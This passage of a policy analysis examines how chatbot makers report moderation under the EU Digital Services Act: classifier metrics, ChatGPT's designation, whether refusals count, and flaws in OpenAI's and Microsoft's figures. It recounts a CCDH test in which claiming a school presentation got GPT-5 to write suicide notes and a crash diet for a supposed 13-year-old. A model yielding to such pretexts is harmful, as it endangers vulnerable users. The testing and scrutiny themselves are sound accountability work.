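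However, the second check starts from content the platform had already moderated, so it can't measure recall. Researchers would also need a random sample of posts the platform left up. Tessa and colleagues suggest that AI could classify the material, but unless people checked part of it, this would introduce the same labelling errors that distort prevalence estimates. They also report that researchers had trouble getting any data, because forms were hard to find and platforms answered slowly and vaguely. The Commission has since adopted detailed rules on how platforms must share internal data, and runs a website where researchers can apply for access.

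### One AI classifier, two sets of figures

Some AI developers, Anthropic among them, already fill in the same forms, and the sampling problem carries over to them directly. Suppose a chatbot gives a million responses, of which 1,000 break the rules. A cheap first filter picks out 600 responses for a closer look, 500 of which break the rules. A second, more careful classifier then blocks 500 of the 600: 450 that break the rules and 50 that don't. The developer can test the second classifier on all the responses or only on those that reached it:

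| | All 1,000,000 responses | The 600 that the first filter picked out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.94% | 83.3% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 45% | 90% |

Both columns are correct, and the template would accept either. Recall looks twice as high in the second column because it leaves out the 500 violations that the first filter missed. Accuracy is much higher in the first column, but only because nearly all of the responses it counts are harmless. Precision is the same in both because it depends only on what the classifier blocked. That makes it the safest of the three metrics to compare between companies, provided their rules and reviewers are similar.

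A developer can prevent most of the confusion by using the form's existing column for contextual information. There it could give the four counts behind the percentages: violations blocked, violations missed, harmless responses blocked and harmless responses let through. It should also explain how it drew the sample, whether it counted responses or conversations, and who decided which ones broke the rules. If it took extra cases from risky conversations, it should give the weights. Readers could then calculate every other measure themselves, including the accuracy of a system that never blocks anything. The confidence interval belongs in the same column because the form has only one box for each value.

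## Reporting on chatbots under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission designed the DSA's reporting templates mainly for services where people post content that others can see. When a chatbot refuses a request or a classifier blocks its answer, there is no post to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed reports using the templates, but whether those reports should count refusals and blocked answers depends on how one interprets a few words of the law.

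### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that until then contained only Google Search and Bing. The Commission gave OpenAI four months, until around the new year, to meet the stricter duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI already had to publish a moderation report on ChatGPT every year, and must now publish one every six months.

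The announcement gives no date for the first of these reports. Article 42 of the DSA allows two months from the day the stricter duties begin to apply, so OpenAI should have to publish it around the end of February 2027. The first report covering a full half-year under those duties, January to June 2027, would follow by the end of August.

The designation is based on OpenAI's own count of 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission publishes such numbers without endorsing the companies' methods, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. Both figures count only people who used ChatGPT to search the web. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI confirmed its published figures exclude all other uses.

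OpenAI's moderation figures are hard to turn into rates because it closes accounts for what people do anywhere in ChatGPT, while the figure of 159.1 million users covers only search. If OpenAI closed 100,000 accounts in the EU, dividing by the number of search users would give 63 closures per 100,000 users. But if 250 million people in the EU used ChatGPT in some way, the correct rate would be 40 per 100,000.

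### Whether the designation covers conversations

The European Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. The Commission didn't say whether the stricter duties apply when ChatGPT answers without searching. Users can't easily tell in advance whether it will search. They no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically determines when a question calls for the live web (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

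Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*, reported that a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament had already asked whether ChatGPT's search and conversation functions were one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps.

On the narrow reading, the designation would leave most conversations uncovered, according to Politico's reporting cited in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026). The stricter duties should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but they may not apply when the same person then talks through whom to vote for. Misinformation could do at least as much damage in the second case.

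Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue for a wider reading. Article 34 requires a very large service to assess the risks from its design and from "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one of these. The Commission also says that the designation lets it investigate any related system where applicable. But Vermeulen and Lemoine's comparison with Snapchat supports the narrower reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging.

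In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into Grok, the chatbot built into X. But Grok's answers often appear as public posts on a platform that the Commission had already designated, so the case is a weak precedent for private chatbot conversations.

For the risk assessment, the wider reading is more persuasive. The same model generates answers with or without search, and OpenAI could hardly assess how ChatGPT's search answers affect an election while ignoring ChatGPT's other answers about candidates. However, the wider reading would not bring refusals into the moderation report, which has its own legal basis. OpenAI might therefore have to assess how often ChatGPT misleads voters without having to enter refusals in the template.

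Researchers might learn more than readers of the template. Their right to request internal data depends on the risks they want to study, whether or not the company has moderated anything. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for data on how often ChatGPT gave harmful answers about self-harm. But the process is slow and uncertain. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications for data by the end of 2025, and that researchers withdrew six.

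### Whether a refusal counts as content moderation

Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines content moderation as what a provider does to detect and deal with content "provided by recipients of the service" that is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. For a chatbot, the recipients are its users. The definition includes making such content harder to see or find and stopping users from providing it, such as by closing their accounts.

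Microsoft relies on the DSA's definition of content moderation to leave refusals out of its Bing reports. Those reports are the closest precedent for ChatGPT's, because Bing had reported as a very large search engine for almost three years when ChatGPT joined the category. In a footnote to the *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for January to June 2026, Microsoft argues that Bing's generative AI features don't generally moderate content in the DSA's sense, because users don't provide the outputs and Bing doesn't host them. Microsoft still describes its filters, but as extra information.

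A chatbot may also refuse a request because of its training rather than by applying a written rule. Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* quotes the law professor Joan Barata, who observes that developers implement some of a chatbot's content policies technically instead of writing them as rules. When a platform removes a threatening post, a person or an automated system has compared the post with the platform's terms, but when a model declines to write a threatening letter, no letter exists and there may have been no such comparison.

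If someone pastes a neighbour's address into a chatbot and asks for help frightening them, the prompt itself may break the developer's terms, and a classifier that flags it has detected information provided by a user. It shouldn't matter that nobody else could see the prompt. Users also provide the images they upload to Bing's image search, and Microsoft (2025) counted 152,961 uploads of suspected child sexual abuse images that it blocked there in the first half of 2025, although Bing doesn't let users share content with one another.

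Some outputs are also mostly the user's own work. A user can paste in a page of racist propaganda and ask the model to translate it or correct its grammar. The model produces the final wording, but the user provided nearly everything objectionable in it.

The definition fits poorly with a model's learned refusals and with blocks on answers the model composed. It fits much better when a classifier blocks a request after reading the prompt or an uploaded file. This distinction is awkward because developers filter both prompts and answers. Suppose a developer blocks 1,000 harmful answers a month and reports none of them. If it then moves the filter to the prompts and blocks the same 1,000 requests, its reported moderation could rise from zero to 1,000 with no change in what users receive.

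Whether a chatbot's answers count as users' content also affects liability. As Stan explains, platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload, and calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were other people's content. A developer that says the answers come from its model has a good reason not to report blocking them, but it weakens its own claim to that protection. If the Commission treated answers as users' content, it could demand figures on blocked answers, but developers might then make the same argument in court to avoid liability when an answer harmed someone.

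### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's first report covers 17 February to 31 December 2024. The DSA requires companies to report the possible error rate of their automated moderation. Under that heading, OpenAI wrote that a new version of its Moderation API, a tool that scores text and images for several kinds of harm, had improved by 42% on an internal test.

The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots a classifier's precision against its recall at every threshold. The area summarises performance across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. An improvement of 42% could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.71, or from 0.65 to 0.92. Even with the exact areas, a reader couldn't work out how many removals were mistakes, because that depends on the threshold OpenAI chose.

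The 42% result is for the public version of the tool, so it may not describe the specially trained version that OpenAI said it used on shared conversations and on GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT that users build. OpenAI also said that the new version handled Spanish, German, Polish and several other languages better than the old one had handled English. That is relevant to European users, but like the 42%, it is a comparison with an unknown starting point.

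OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies the company's first report to use the standard templates. It lists five services: ChatGPT Search, ChatGPT, GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. By listing ChatGPT separately from its search function, OpenAI accepted that at least some of what happens in the chat product belongs in a DSA report, though the listing doesn't commit the company to counting refusals.

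Most usefully, the letter explains that OpenAI reported warnings to users as suspensions of the service. OpenAI sometimes sends these warnings before taking any other action, and it probably counted them as suspensions because the template has no separate category for them. If OpenAI warned 900 users and suspended 100, the template would show 1,000 suspensions, ten times the real number. Warnings may well outnumber suspensions, since OpenAI's 2024 report describes an automatic system that sends users warnings as their violations build up.

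OpenAI also counts each action separately when it takes several against one item. If it disables 50 shared conversations and closes the 50 accounts behind them, it reports 100 actions. This is a reasonable way to count actions, but the total in this example is twice the number of violating items.

Response times also need careful interpretation. For each broad category of violation, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and then the median of those medians, without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose the first of a category's three subcategories has 1,000 reports with a median of one hour, the second has three with a median of 50 hours, and the third has two with a median of 100 hours. The published median would be 50 hours, although OpenAI had dealt with about half of all the reports within an hour.

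OpenAI received no orders from EU governments to act against illegal content in 2025, while Bing received 31 in the first half of 2026. These counts are weak evidence of which service is safer, because officials can order a company to take down a page they have seen, but they can't see a private conversation unless somebody shows it to them.

### What Anthropic and Microsoft reported

Anthropic's February 2026 report covers parts of Claude.ai from May to December 2025. Anthropic called the templates "not always suitable" for this kind of service and completed them as far as it considered feasible. The company treated the training that makes Claude decline harmful requests as outside the DSA's scope and described it only as background.

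It is less clear from Anthropic's overview whether the totals include responses that a classifier stopped. Anthropic lists "prompt classifiers" among the protections built into the model, and it places those protections outside the law's scope. But it also says that it has reported on its proactive detection systems, and classifiers are a large part of how it detects violations.

Anthropic reports on web addresses that its outside search provider blocks at its direction. Those figures depend partly on the provider's systems and could change if Anthropic switched provider. The report also covers eight months, so readers can't compare its account actions with Anthropic's half-yearly worldwide ban counts. The next report will cover all of 2026, which should make comparisons easier. Anthropic reports once a year because it put its EU user numbers well below 45 million in the six months to October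 2025.

In its reports on Bing, a very large search engine with generative AI, Microsoft said it restricted access to its image generator 8,253 times in the first half of 2025 after users tried to get around its safety systems. It did not report how many images it declined to make. If ten blocked requests led to each restriction, Microsoft would have left more than 80,000 blocks out of its reports.

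Microsoft also reported 3,711 appeals about the image generator. These came from all over the world and one person could appeal several times, so dividing them by the 8,253 restrictions, which gives 45%, does not reliably show the share of restrictions that users contested. In its 2026 report, Microsoft says it tracks precision, recall, error rate, under-blocking and over-blocking for its prompt filters, but it gives no values for them.

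### Five events and the template

The template may include little of a chatbot's safety work, as a hypothetical case shows. A user in France asks ChatGPT for messages to frighten a neighbour, and the model refuses. The user rephrases the request, and a classifier stops the model partway through its answer. A third attempt succeeds, and the user publishes the conversation through a shared link. OpenAI disables the link and bans the account. Someone else reports that ChatGPT's search function shows a website with the neighbour's private photographs, and OpenAI blocks that result.

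| Event | Whose content it concerns | Does it enter the template? |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused prompt** | An answer the model never wrote | No, on Microsoft's and Anthropic's reading |
| **Blocked output** | The model's | Probably not, though a block on the prompt would have a better claim |
| **Disabled shared link** | A conversation that the user published | Yes, as a restriction on visibility |
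| **Banned account** | The user's | Yes, if the ban was for content |
| **Blocked search result** | Another website's | Yes for OpenAI and Anthropic, no for Microsoft |

The shared link is the easiest case because it works like a post on a social network. The ban is nearly as clear, but its classification depends on the reason for it. OpenAI's 2024 report covers accounts it closed for content-related violations. A ban for using a service from an unsupported country doesn't obviously concern content, so a company's DSA figure could be much smaller than its total for EU bans even if both are correct.

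Companies differ on whether to count blocked search results as moderation in their DSA reports. Microsoft argues that the owners of websites in Bing's index aren't "recipients of the service", and it publishes figures on removals of their pages separately. It cites Recital 77 of the DSA, but that recital covers how to count a search engine's active users, so it gives limited support for leaving out removals. OpenAI lists blocked search results among its moderation measures, and Anthropic reports blocked web addresses. Two search services could therefore block the same page for the same reason and report different totals.

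The five events would occur in very different numbers. Suppose that in one month OpenAI's models refuse 10,000 harmful requests in the EU and its classifiers block 500 outputs. It also bans 20 accounts, disables five links and blocks two search results. The template would show 27 of these 10,527 events, or about 0.3%.

Suppose a new model refuses only 5,000 of those 10,000 requests and answers the rest. The users don't share the answers, and OpenAI's other systems don't detect them. The template still shows 27 actions, although users have received 5,000 additional harmful answers.

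OpenAI could make its reports more informative without a change in the law. The templates include a text field for a measure of users' exposure to forbidden content, and OpenAI already estimates how often its models break its content policies. It could enter those estimates in that field, say whether they cover all of ChatGPT or only search, and list refusals and blocked outputs separately from the official totals.

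### A test of ChatGPT's reporting form

Because private chats produce few complaints, a developer should handle those it receives with particular care. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harm, tested how OpenAI handled complaints. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers created an account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot hesitated, they sometimes added that the material was for a presentation.

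The next day they used OpenAI's EU web form to report the 20 most harmful responses, one at a time. These included fictional suicide notes and a plan for a very low-calorie diet. They then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days, without saying which report it was answering or what it would do about the response.

The test is good evidence that a user could report harmful answers and get almost no replies, but weak evidence of how often this happens. All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so a single fault, such as a filter for duplicate messages, could explain all 19 missing replies. CCDH also couldn't see whether OpenAI had read the reports or changed anything as a result.

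It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. Under Article 16, a hosting service has to confirm that it has received a notice of illegal content and tell the sender what it decided. CCDH selected responses because they were harmful to a child, and some may have been legal. OpenAI could also argue that Article 16 doesn't cover the reports at all, because an answer written by its model isn't content that it hosts for a user. The girl in the test would have had no way of knowing this, since OpenAI had directed EU users to the form.

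The template would not reveal the problem. If OpenAI treated the reports as notices, it would enter 20 under the category the sender had chosen, whether it had answered one or all of them. A median response time would not reveal the problem either if the company counted only the notices it had dealt with. A company that answers one report in 20 after an hour and ignores the rest could publish a median of one hour. Readers would also need the number of notices still unanswered at the end of the period.

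People who get no reply to a notice have little reason to report again, so the number of later notices may fall while the number of harmful answers stays the same.

### The AI Act's code of practice

The EU regulates AI separately under the AI Act, which has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. According to Anthropic, which decided to sign it, the code requires companies to write Safety and Security Frameworks on how they assess and reduce systemic risks, especially catastrophic ones such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should also keep monitoring them after release and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code does not appear to require any standard rate from everyday use, such as a refusal rate, a flag rate or the share of responses that break the rules. A developer may use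 such rates as evidence in the documents it sends to the AI Office, but the public would see at most a summary of those documents.
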